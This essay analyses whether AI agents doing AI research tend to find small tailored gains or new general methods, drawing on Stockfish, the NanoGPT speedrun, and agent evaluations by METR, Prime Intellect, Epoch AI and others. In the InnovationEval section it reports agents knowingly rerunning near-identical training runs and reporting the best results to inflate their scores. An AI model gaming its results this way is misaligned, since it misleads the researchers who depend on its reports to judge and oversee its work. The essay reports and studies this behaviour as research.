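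Sutton objects less to complicated results than to people working them out by hand. He wants researchers to build methods that can discover the world's complexity on their own. If an automated researcher finds thousands of techniques, and finds more when it has more compute, the research process is a general method even though each technique is bespoke. Sutton's examples show that human effort was a poor substitute for search and learning, but they are weaker evidence about what would happen if search and learning produced the bespoke techniques.

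### What happened in computer chess

The chess engine Stockfish shows what many small improvements can achieve together. Volunteers write changes to the program and test them on Fishtest, a network of donated computers that has played more than 10 billion games. SPEC's *706.stockfish_r*, which describes a version of the engine used to measure computer speed, credits Stockfish to thousands of contributions.

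The chess engine Stockfish chooses moves by searching ahead and evaluating the positions it reaches. Until 2020, it evaluated them with rules that experts had written and tuned by hand. Version 11, released in January 2020, was 50 Elo points stronger than version 10. (A player rated 100 Elo points higher than an opponent scores about 64% against them.) The Stockfish team attributed the progress to hundreds of improvements, including better judgement of attacks on the king and better ways to abandon unpromising lines of play.

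Gains in strength can also stand for gains in efficiency. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) uses the formula

software efficiency factor = e^(Elo gain ÷ 143)

By this measure, 50 points are equivalent to making the program 1.42 times as fast, or to about 70 separate speed-ups of 0.5%.

In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions, based on a design from shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It was trained on millions of positions that a program had evaluated by searching to moderate depth. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the network beat the hand-written rules by 93 points in one test and 89 in another. Estimates of the total gain in version 12 are higher, and *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), a study of chess, puts it at about 130 points.

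Ratings from the Computer Chess Index (2026) make it possible to compare this step with the slower progress before and after it.

| Period | Gain in games of about 8 seconds a side | Gain in games of about 1 minute | Gain in games of about 2½ minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions 8 to 11, November 2016 to January 2020 | 126 | 104 | 131 |
| Versions 11 to 12, January to September 2020 | 168 | 105 | 90 |
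| Versions 12 to 18, September 2020 to January 2026 | 227 | 139 | 135 |

In under eight months, the engine made between a quarter and a third of its improvement over nine years. Most of the rest came in smaller steps. The periods after the change included large improvements to the network and its training, so the table does not perfectly separate general methods from bespoke ones.

The network also made much earlier work obsolete. *SF wiki exploration*, a forum post that quotes the project's documentation, says the hand-written evaluation was about 250 points weaker by the time the developers deleted it in August 2023. According to Stockfish, version 16.1, released in 2024, was the first without it. Many automated researchers in 2019 could have spent their time perfecting rules that would be gone within five years, while their work on the program's search would have kept more of its value.

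*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. Stockfish's strongest rival was Leela Chess Zero, a more general system that learned chess by playing against itself and had little built-in knowledge beyond the rules. Stockfish overtook it by placing a network hundreds of times smaller inside a search program that people had refined for years, and the combination could run on a phone.

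However, the small network now depends on the large one. Developers train it on hundreds of billions of positions that a Leela network has scored, according to the September 2026 announcement of Stockfish 19. That release also added inputs describing pairs of pawns, so chess-specific knowledge has returned, this time inside the network. A general method provided the training data, and bespoke work made the result fast and strong on ordinary hardware.

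Chess is a favourable case for small improvements because a test game can take seconds, the rules never change, and strength is easy to measure. Even so, a long series of successful patches did not by itself lead to the network, because the crucial idea came from another game. A company could use agents to reproduce the whole Fishtest process and still miss such an idea if it tested only changes to its existing program.

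### Improvements within an agent's reach

Agents might also concentrate on small techniques because those are the only ones they can find. Cunningham and Shetty of METR compare this to picking apples with a robot that is cheap and fast but can reach only the lower branches. People are slower but can pick the whole tree.

The model describes the share of possible improvements that remain undiscovered:

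share remaining = λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of improvements that agents can find, x_H and x_A are spending on human and agent labour, and r_H and r_A measure how quickly each finds improvements. The first term covers improvements that either can find, and the second covers those that only people can find. Extra spending on agents reduces the first term but has no effect on the second.

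Suppose agents can find half of all improvements, and find those ten times as fast as people do for the same money. One unit of spending is the amount people would need to find 63% of all improvements without agents. The table shows the share of improvements found with different budgets.

| Budget | People only | Agents only | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 32% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 50% | 58% |
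| 1 | 63% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 86% | 50% | 91% |

The best strategy is to spend the first 0.22 units on agents and the rest on people. At the switch, the agents have found almost nine tenths of the improvements they can reach, and another dollar produces the same progress whether it is spent on agents or people. Doubling the number of agents would not replace the people, because the new agents would look for the same improvements.

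Each better generation of agents therefore produces a burst of progress, which fades once the agents have found what is newly within their reach. Human research then continues at the same proportional rate as before. Frequent model releases could make a series of these bursts look like smooth acceleration.

Cunningham and Shetty expect the effect to vary across AI research. Agents need few resources to test prompts and the tools around a model, so they should be able to find many improvements there. Pretraining is less favourable, because a researcher may have to wait a long time to learn whether an idea works at full scale. The threshold example gives a similar result for a different reason. In that example, agents stop when further tests would take too many resources, while here they stop when they run out of useful ideas.

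In a second version of the model, the agents work on AI research itself, so the improvements they find extend the reach of the next generation. This process can sustain itself without human help if

f(λ) × β > 1

where f(λ) is the density of improvements at the edge of the agents' current reach and β is the amount of extra reach that each improvement provides. Suppose that raising the agents' reach by one point exposes another 0.8% of all improvements, and that finding 1% of all improvements raises reach by 1.5 points. The product is 1.2, so each step leads to a larger one. If improvements became scarcer higher up and the density fell to 0.5, the product would be 0.75 and progress would fade.

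The earlier law of motion cannot describe such a gap because it represents all of software with a single number. Two companies could have equally efficient software even if one got there by exhausting the easy improvements and the other by finding a few deep ones. Agents would help the second company much more.

Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that a human discovery can create new opportunities for agents, but their model leaves out this important connection between deep and shallow work because its equations assume a fixed set of improvements. After Stockfish adopted its network, developers could improve the network's design, inputs and training data, none of which had existed before. One deep discovery might therefore give agents years of bespoke work.

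The argument for diminishing returns may also stop applying once AI can do all the research. *An Apple-Picking Model for AI R&D*, an online commentary with almost the same title, makes this point about experiments in the next year or two. If agents run out of improvements in those experiments, the reason may only be that they cannot yet do some parts of research. Once they can do every part, λ in the model would reach 1 and the second term would disappear. λ could also rise quickly, since Pachocki's comparison with mathematics suggests that a single upgrade might greatly extend what agents can find.

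### The case for a new paradigm

It would take about 2,300 independent gains of 0.1% to match one advance that makes software ten times as efficient (1.001^2,300 ≈ 10). With the numbers in the threshold example, each gain needs 400 test runs, so confirming all of them would cost about $92 million. The same money would pay for 920 tests of radical ideas at $100,000 each. Testing the radical ideas would be a better use of the compute even if only two of them produced a tenfold gain.

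A tenfold gain is also much easier to tell apart from noise than a gain of 0.1%. But testing a new idea fairly is difficult, because an early version may have bugs, poor hyperparameters or slow kernels, while the established method has been refined for years. Cheap labour could reduce this disadvantage, since agents could write good kernels for a new design and tune it thoroughly before anybody compared it with a transformer. This bespoke work could help researchers recognize a new general method.

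One possible advance is far better sample efficiency, which means learning more from the same amount of data. By a common estimate, a person has heard or read roughly 100 million words by the early teens. SmolLM3 was trained on 11 trillion tokens, about 100,000 times as many. The comparison is rough, because people also learn from sight, touch and action, and evolution shaped the brain beforehand. But it shows that a learning system can do much more with far less text.

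Techniques that let models learn from less data could have effects that compute-saving techniques do not. A hospital may have only a few hundred records of a rare disease, and faster training does not produce more of them. A model that could learn well from a few hundred examples would be useful in many fields where data is scarce. It might also learn to judge research ideas by studying the few very large training runs that companies have done.

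It is uncertain whether automated researchers could find such a method. Under the apple-picking model, agents that are good only at local search, meaning small changes to an existing design, might not find it. Muon is a more encouraging example. A contestant developed it on a model small enough to train in minutes, and developers have since used it for models as large as Kimi K2. Repeated quick tests on a narrow problem can therefore produce a general method, at least when its benefits appear at small scale.

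U-Net skip connections, another of the contest's deep improvements, came from a 2015 idea in computer vision, and Stockfish's network came from shogi. An automated researcher could read the literature of many fields and try far more such transfers than a human specialist. These transfers are a plausible route to general methods. They require broad knowledge and a lot of patient implementation, and agents could provide both before they had exceptional research taste.

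### The cost of piling up techniques

Techniques that work separately can interfere with each other. For example, one may store numbers in a compact format while another relies on a kernel that can read only the usual format. A company with 1,000 small techniques would have 499,500 pairs of them. Testing every pair for a 0.1% effect, at $40,000 per pair, would cost about $20 billion. In practice, the company would test groups of techniques together and accept that it would miss some harmful combinations.

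The techniques also need retesting when conditions change. Repeating the original tests on 1,000 techniques would cost $40 million for each new model. That would be worthwhile for a $1 billion training run if the gains are real and largely independent, because together they could make training about 2.7 times as efficient. The expense is much harder to justify if most of the gains overlap.

Small gains can also be fragile because they depend on the hardware. In January 2025, one change to Stockfish sped the program up by 1.73% on one desktop processor, 1.03% on another and 0.74% on a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250112-2021* (2025). Some changes speed up one machine and slow down another. When SPEC turned Stockfish into a standard test for many kinds of computer, its engineers disabled, removed or replaced chip-specific code.

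Bespoke gains that don't carry over to the next model also contribute less to long-run growth than they seem to. Suppose general methods double software efficiency with every generation, and agents then add 30% by tuning each model separately. Efficiency over four generations would be 1.3, 2.6, 5.2 and 10.4, instead of 1, 2, 4 and 8 without the tuning. Every model is better, but efficiency still only doubles each generation. Bespoke work would raise the growth rate only if the percentage it added kept rising.

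Stockfish's developers try to control complexity by setting a higher standard for adding code than for removing it. Under the guidelines in *Creating my first test*, volunteers should submit one idea at a time, and any patch that adds much complexity must bring a large benefit. A speed-up should be around 0.5% to be worth adding, far above the thresholds in the AI example. To remove code, a volunteer only has to show that the engine does not get noticeably weaker. One such test took about 129,000 games and let the developers delete a small adjustment based on the number of pawns.

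Automated researchers could do the same for AI software, testing old techniques and removing those that no longer helped, but they would need a reason to do it. If a company rewarded agents only for measured gains, the agents might keep adding code and leave the maintenance to somebody else.

People might then lose track of how their own systems work, a risk of automated research that Toner and colleagues warn about. A person can read a paper about one new optimizer, but not 26,000 changes, even if each comes with a clear explanation. Companies could ask other AI systems to review and summarize the code, but staff would have to rely on those systems to detect dangerous interactions. A company that wanted its employees to understand the whole system might have to reject many small techniques that would save it money.

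## What AI agents have contributed to public research so far

If cheap research labour favours small techniques, the first signs should appear in work that agents have already done. Most of this work happens inside companies, but some is public, so outsiders can check what an agent changed and how much the change helped. The fullest public record comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, the training contest that produced the Muon optimizer.

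### The NanoGPT speedrun

Contestants in the speedrun, which began in May 2024, train a language model on a fixed collection of web text until its loss on unseen text falls to 3.28. They must use eight H100 chips, but they may change almost everything else, including the network design, the optimizer and the kernels. The contest started from the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with 124 million parameters. Anyone who beats the best time publishes their code, and the next contestant starts from that code.

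By January 2025 contestants had cut the training time from 45 minutes to about three. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists a dozen of the changes they combined, such as storing numbers in the final layer in a compact 8-bit format, limiting some layers to a short stretch of earlier text, and lowering the learning rate linearly towards the end of training. The time then barely changed for half a year before falling by 20% in three months. According to METR, no single change after January 2025 contributed more than 8%.

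METR (2026) classified 77 records by how obvious the idea was and where it came from, with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A shallow change might be a software upgrade or a new value for one setting. A moderate change takes specialist knowledge, and a deep one is a new idea or a surprising transfer from another field. A breakthrough, the top category, is new research that developers elsewhere adopt widely, such as Muon. All the changes together made training 31 times as fast. Shallow and moderate changes account for a factor of about 21, and deep changes and breakthroughs account for the remaining factor of about 1.5.

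The classification by origin gives a similar picture. The last column converts METR's figures into shares of the total on a logarithmic scale.

| Origin of the idea | Example | Combined speed-up | Share of total gain (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or library | A newer version of FlashAttention | 6.7× | 55% |
| Adapted with significant changes | Skip connections from U-Net | 3.0× | 32% |
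| Invented in the contest | Muon | 1.6× | 14% |

These figures understate the value of deep ideas, because a shallow change by a contestant can depend on someone else's deep idea. One record improved by 30% when a contestant switched to FlexAttention, a new software library that had taken other engineers a great deal of work. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, when contestants were mostly catching up with published research, but a third of the later records were inventions.

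The contest is also a favourable test for automated labour. METR interviewed two leading contributors, who had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on compute across all their records, and one said that the bottleneck was ideas. They estimated that a 1% improvement took roughly 16 hours of work. That figure stayed about the same as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, so people did not seem to be running out of small improvements. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

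### What agents added

The contest's official history credits AI agents with four records between late 2025 and early 2026, each shared with a person. Small companies had built these agents for machine learning research.

| Record | System | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | Divided work between chips more efficiently and adjusted the skip connections |
| 60 | Locus | Combined several steps of the loss calculation into one kernel |
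| 69 | Aster | Improved how kernels read and write memory |
| 72 | Station | Raised the lowest learning rate and added an early stage with short texts |

Most of this work is tailored to a narrow setting. The two kernel changes save time only in programs that do the same calculations on similar chips, and the settings in record 72 suit one training schedule. Station also helped everyone in the contest by discovering that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months, but this discovery had no use outside the contest.

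METR rated all four records as shallow or moderate, and none as an invention. Four cases are too few to show that agents invent less than people do. If a third of the agents' records were inventions, as in the later part of the contest overall, a set of four would include none about 20% of the time ((2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.2). Outsiders don't know how much compute the agents used, how many attempts failed, or how much of the direction came from the people who share the credit.

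METR later ran its own agents under known conditions. It gave six models record 78, 32 H100 chips each, and up to $10,000 to spend on model use and chips over five days. When METR timed the results again, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1%. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had made no improvement. Their logs showed progress because they had kept versions that ran fast by chance.

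The contest's maintainer then judged whether each main change from the two best models should be added to the shared code. The table shows some of these judgments, with the gains the agents measured.

| Change | Model | Gain | Maintainer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten the schedule and give more of it to long texts | Opus 4.8 | 0.6–0.8% | Accept, good |
| Narrow the span of text that some layers read late in training | Opus 4.8 | 0.6% | Accept, less general |
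| Keep training past the end of the schedule until the loss reaches the target | Opus 4.8 | 0.55% | Reject, brittle |
| Use averaged weights in the output layer for the final test | GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | Accept, good |
| Load the training text faster | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | Accept, good |
| Stop adjusting part of the network just before the target | GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | Reject, brittle |

GPT-5.5 found the faster loading method by timing each step of training, much as an engineer would. But it also tried about 650 variants that mostly changed the same few settings. The maintainer thought such changes would do little for other models, while people more often contributed new network designs or system improvements that others could reuse.

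At METR's estimate of $2,500 per 1%, people could have gained about 4% for $10,000, well over twice what Opus 4.8 gained. METR considers this estimate very uncertain, partly because it leaves out the time contributors spend thinking and talking about ideas. If each 1% costs people $10,000, Opus 4.8 did better than they would have. Record 78 already included work by agents, so there may have been fewer improvements left of the kind that agents find easily.

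### Catching up and breaking new ground

A second version of the contest counts training steps instead of time. Contestants may change only the optimizer and a few related parts, such as the learning-rate schedule and the model's starting values. This rules out most custom engineering, because a faster kernel does not reduce the number of steps.

The AI company Prime Intellect ran agents on this version of the nanogpt speedrun for two weeks. The agents did about 10,000 training runs, using around 14,000 hours on H200 chips, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. Prime Intellect thought the agents had struggled to find new ideas, possibly because they focused too much on other contestants' submissions.

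For its next experiment, Prime Intellect cut off the agents' internet access. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, covers 153 runs by 18 models, some of which lasted more than a week on eight H200 chips. The agents started from a well-tuned version that needed 3,290 steps. The human record was by then 2,600.

| Model | Steps in its best run | Share of the gap to the human record |
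|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

Most models found similar ideas, but the better ones gained more from them by testing carefully. Weaker models rejected a whole family of techniques after one bad run, or treated a crash in their own code as proof that an idea was wrong. Stronger models repeated uncertain tests and retried failed ideas when the rest of the program had changed. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, deleted two techniques that had helped it set an earlier record, because a later change had made them useless. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together.

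The best agents removed parts of their own work, which has some bearing on the worry that automated research would accumulate techniques that nobody removes. But they had only one program to maintain, and they could quickly tell from a score whether a part still mattered.

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Fable 5's 17% reduction in steps is not comparable with the 1.5% in METR's test because the two models had different starting points. Fable 5 began well behind the best human work, so it could gain a lot by finding improvements similar to ones in the literature, while Opus 4.8 had to improve a record that already contained many of them. Prime Intellect also cites NanoGPT-Bench, a test by the company Intology, in which agents with 2.7 days on eight H100 chips recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress.

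Prime Intellect is not confident that methods from the speedrun contest would help train large models. Muon's wide use shows that a speedrun method can, but there is no public evidence that the methods behind any of the agents' records have done so.

### Autoresearch and AlphaEvolve

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a very simple research agent called autoresearch in March 2026. It edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the loss falls. It then tries another change, and can run about a hundred experiments overnight.

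Karpathy left an AI agent working for about two days on nanochat, a small chatbot project whose code he had already tuned by hand. The agent tried around 700 changes and kept about 20. Together, these cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or about 0.6% per change on average. Some fixed oversights in Karpathy's code, such as a missing multiplier in the attention calculation and poor optimizer settings.

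Autoresearch is one of the few cases in which somebody checked whether an agent's gains carried over to another model. The agent worked on a model with 12 layers, and Karpathy reported that its improvements also helped one with 24. This shows that the changes did not work only at one model size, but both models are tiny compared with those of leading companies. The changes were also specific to nanochat. For example, the agent added a missing multiplier, which would not help a developer whose code already had it.

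AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works on a much larger scale. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Somebody therefore has to supply a working program and a test that a computer can run.

Google's AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in the company's data centres, which Google says recovers an average of 0.7% of its computing power worldwide. It also found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications in a kernel used to train Gemini, Google's main language model. The kernel became 23% faster, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time, so speeding it up had a small overall effect, as Amdahl's law predicts.

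Google measured these gains on the systems it uses, so there was no question of whether they would carry over to larger models. Both techniques are tailored to Google's systems, and the scheduling rule would be of little use to a company with different machines and jobs. But 0.7% of Google's computing power is worth a great deal, so a technique built for one company can still be valuable if that company is large enough.

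AlphaEvolve has also found a general method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where a method from 1969 needs 49. An agent guided by an automatic score can therefore find general results, as long as a computer can check the answer. METR treats the achievements of both systems as anecdotes because people mostly publish their successes.

### Questions without a score

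Much of machine learning research has no single number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such work with questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to a leading conference but not yet published, so the answers were not on the internet or in the models' training data. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation, because the agent works on the same question as the original researchers without seeing their work.

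An agent using Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two research questions. One was about the personalities that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data receives data unlike its training data. The agent had six days for each question, $3,000 for model use, and additional money for chips. It could search the web and send drafts to several AI reviewers. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agent's papers on the conference's scale, from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

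The agents did the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical problem on their own, including repeated crashes on four rented machines. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The original authors also noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own.

The agents failed at developing those hypotheses. They started with the most ambitious one, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, and gave it up when the result was poor. The agent studying personalities had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would, which one of the original authors called a huge leap.

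AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never rethought the experiments. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, so a lack of computing power did not cause these failures.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different agent program, and saw nearly all the same problems. Still, two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two of the researchers are also known for a particular position in the debate on self-improving AI, as noted in their publication, AI as Normal Technology. Nobody tested human researchers under the same six-day limit. The original authors had worked on their questions for months, so a capable person might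 also have produced a weak paper in six days.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test with a clearer point of comparison. Agents have to invent a technique for training a model further after pretraining, and the standard is a recent paper's method, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and the models in the main test had not seen that paper.

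GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the paper's improvement by a generous count, but its method made training slower. With equal training time, it achieved 15%, apparently by copying existing methods it had access to. Claude Fable 5 achieved none of the improvement. Both agents repeated almost identical training runs and reported the best results, which made useless changes look effective. Their logs show that they knew this would inflate their scores.

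Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did not fully match it either. GPT-6 Astra got the furthest, reconstructing part of the method without saying where it came from. Fable 5.1 tried to reconstruct the method but gave up after several bad results. Agents evidently also struggle to put a known idea into practice when their first attempts fail.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do themselves. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. However, Epoch AI does not build leading models, so the test is better evidence about research judgement in general than about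 the ability to find better training methods.

### How quickly the results date

The tests above used different models, and most of those models were no longer the newest by December 2026.

| Test | Published in 2026 | Main models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's speedrun test | July | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Training 1.5% and 1% faster |
| Shadow evaluations | August | Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8's two papers rejected; GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways |
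| Prime Intellect's optimizer test | August | Fable 5, Opus 5 | 82% and 54% of the gap closed |
| InnovationEval | October | GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 | 15% and none of the paper's gain |
| Epoch AI's real-work test | November | Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | 82% and 65% of marks; no task at employee standard |

The choice of model made a large difference in Prime Intellect's results. GPT-5.5, one of the two best models in METR's test, closed 8% of the gap to the human record, and Fable 5 closed ten times as much. METR would probably have seen larger gains with Fable 5, though improving a record is harder than catching up with one. Some of the difference between models was also luck, since two runs of the same model typically ended about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, and Prime Intellect continued only the most promising runs.

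Results on Epoch AI's work tasks have been less consistent. In February, Anson Ho tried to automate his own job there, and AI failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored an average of 65%. Three weeks later, Fable 5.2 scored 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra was still at 65%. If the tasks and marking stayed the same, Fable improved much more between versions than Astra did.

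Results on open-ended research may remain true for longer than results on speed. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 still fell short on InnovationEval, although they were newer than the models in the main test and had probably seen the answer. In November 2026, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reported that five models had missed the target on a set of 25 research challenges, with 12 hours and access to H100 chips. But nobody has published a shadow evaluation of Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so the rejections in August are weak evidence about what agents could do by December.

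### Limited agents or limited tests

Agents' successes in public research have mostly been small, measurable and tailored to particular problems. This may be because of how developers train agents, or because the tests reward only this kind of result.

The tests partly explain why agents' gains have been small. In the speedrun, autoresearch and AlphaEvolve, a computer can score a change quickly, and a gain of half a per cent counts as success. It makes sense for an agent with a fixed budget to take several such gains before risking it all on a new theory. Human contestants do much the same, since most of their later records are small too. AI as Normal Technology predicts fast progress wherever results are easy to check, and notes that companies already use agents productively to make AI systems more efficient.

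Test design is a less convincing explanation for agents' weak results when the tests require larger contributions. InnovationEval required a new method and the shadow evaluations required original research, and agents fell well short in both. People and agents compete under the same rules in the speedrun, but the maintainer found people's changes more general. The lack of new ideas in its runs surprised Prime Intellect, which could not tell whether the contest or the models were responsible.

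A larger experiment comes closer to distinguishing between the two explanations. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a December 2026 study in which 936 agents worked for 12 weeks and produced 936 studies. People chose broad themes, and the agents chose their own hypotheses and methods, with no single score to improve. Of the agents' studies, 20% introduced a new method, concept or type of problem, compared with 89% of recent papers by people. Without human direction, the agents tended to choose small models and minor variations on existing benchmarks.

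This is the best evidence that the preference for small steps comes from the agents, although the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Researchers drop many projects that lead nowhere and post papers when they have something new to report, while each agent typically took one study to publication. Some of the ratings for novelty and significance also came from language models that had read only the text. Even so, about 190 of the 936 studies (20%) had something new in them. If agents can produce studies like these cheaply enough, even a low rate of new ideas could yield many of them, provided somebody can find the good ones.

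In the shadow evaluations, agents began with ambitious hypotheses and retreated to safer ones after a few weak experiments, which suggests that they do not simply prefer small ideas. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity, had poor judgement, or could not let go of an approach once they had chosen it. Whatever the cause, an agent that gives up too early will finish mostly small projects, because new methods often perform badly until somebody has worked on them for a while.

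Developers may be able to train this weakness away. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an AI reviewer that can recognize good research could supply the score for reinforcement learning on open-ended questions. In their tests, the AI reviewers mostly rejected the agents' drafts, as the human experts did. But both papers were bad, so the tests don't show whether the reviewers would have recognized a good one. The most lenient reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

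Predictions about research after automation depend on why agents make small improvements. If the reason is that labour is cheap and testing is expensive, better agents will face the same costs and may keep making small improvements. If the reason is that agents cannot yet keep working on a difficult idea through repeated failures, the pattern could change within a few model generations. The public evidence fits the second explanation better. In METR's test, people who could have paid for the same experiments still found more general improvements than the agents did, at what METR estimates was a lower cost.

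## What the records of OpenAI and Anthropic show

Most evidence about the research agents do inside AI companies comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI published two reports on its own research in September and November 2026, and Anthropic has published figures on how much work its Claude models do. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Many of these numbers measure how busy agents are or how productive people feel, which is only indirect evidence of how fast models improve.

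### How OpenAI uses agents

OpenAI measures agents' effort in agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of continuous work by one agent. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In June, agents still worked fewer hours than people. The November report uses a different measure, agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, which rose from 0.5 in May to 5.7 in October. Calendar days include weekends, so 5.7 a day is about 40 a week, or eight per day over a five-day working week.

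This measure counts running time, so an agent that repeats a useless test for eight hours adds as much to it as one that finds a serious bug in that time. Spending is easier to compare with human labour. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day in October, twice the cost of eight hours of an engineer's time at METR's rate of $150 an hour. At the 90th percentile, they cost $23,000 a day. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price to run its own models, but agents are no longer a minor expense.

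OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. The number per active experimenter in August was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI links the rise to both its Codex agent and a larger supply of compute, so the increase alone does not show how much Codex contributed.

The share of tasks that agents finish alone is better evidence of what they can do. OpenAI estimates that this share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The table shows how much success depends on the kind of work. Its figures for technical questions and for environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), published by the Russian technology site iXBT.

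| Kind of work | Tasks agents complete on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving models | 25% |

OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in the tasks researchers delegate. If researchers delegated equal numbers of monitoring tasks, at which agents succeed 79% of the time, and inference-coding tasks, at which they succeed 25% of the time, the overall success rate would be 52%. If monitoring grew to 70% of the tasks, the rate would rise to 63% without any improvement in the agents. The overall rate could also understate improvement if researchers delegated harder work as they came to trust the agents.

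Cheap labour should make custom work such as inference code and training environments worthwhile, but these tasks have the lowest success rates in the table. Agents can still be useful there under supervision. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve the software that serves its models to customers, which cut serving costs by 20%.

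### Who had the ideas

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas in its two latest flagship models came from. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) summarises the answers. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they considered central and said models had helped implement those ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pretraining researchers developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another came up with the main idea alone but found that it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named for both models.

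These are people's judgements of their own work, and an idea that comes out of a conversation has no clear owner. The question also covered only central ideas, so the answers would not show whether agents had found hundreds of small improvements to either model.

Researchers at OpenAI still thought agents were worse than people at choosing research directions and at judging code, data and scientific writing. But one pretraining researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

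### Code and speed tests at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Merging code means adding it to the shared version that everyone uses. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code, up from a few per cent before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

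Anthropic also gives each new model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model, and it has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

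The comparison between models is more informative than the 52-fold speedup, because the size of a speedup depends on how slow the starting code was. If the whole gain came from using the chip better, the starting code must have used less than 2% of the chip's capacity (1 ÷ 52). No company would run a large training job that inefficiently. When METR started its agents from a speedrun record that people had refined for almost two years, Claude Opus 4.8 improved on it by only 1.5%.

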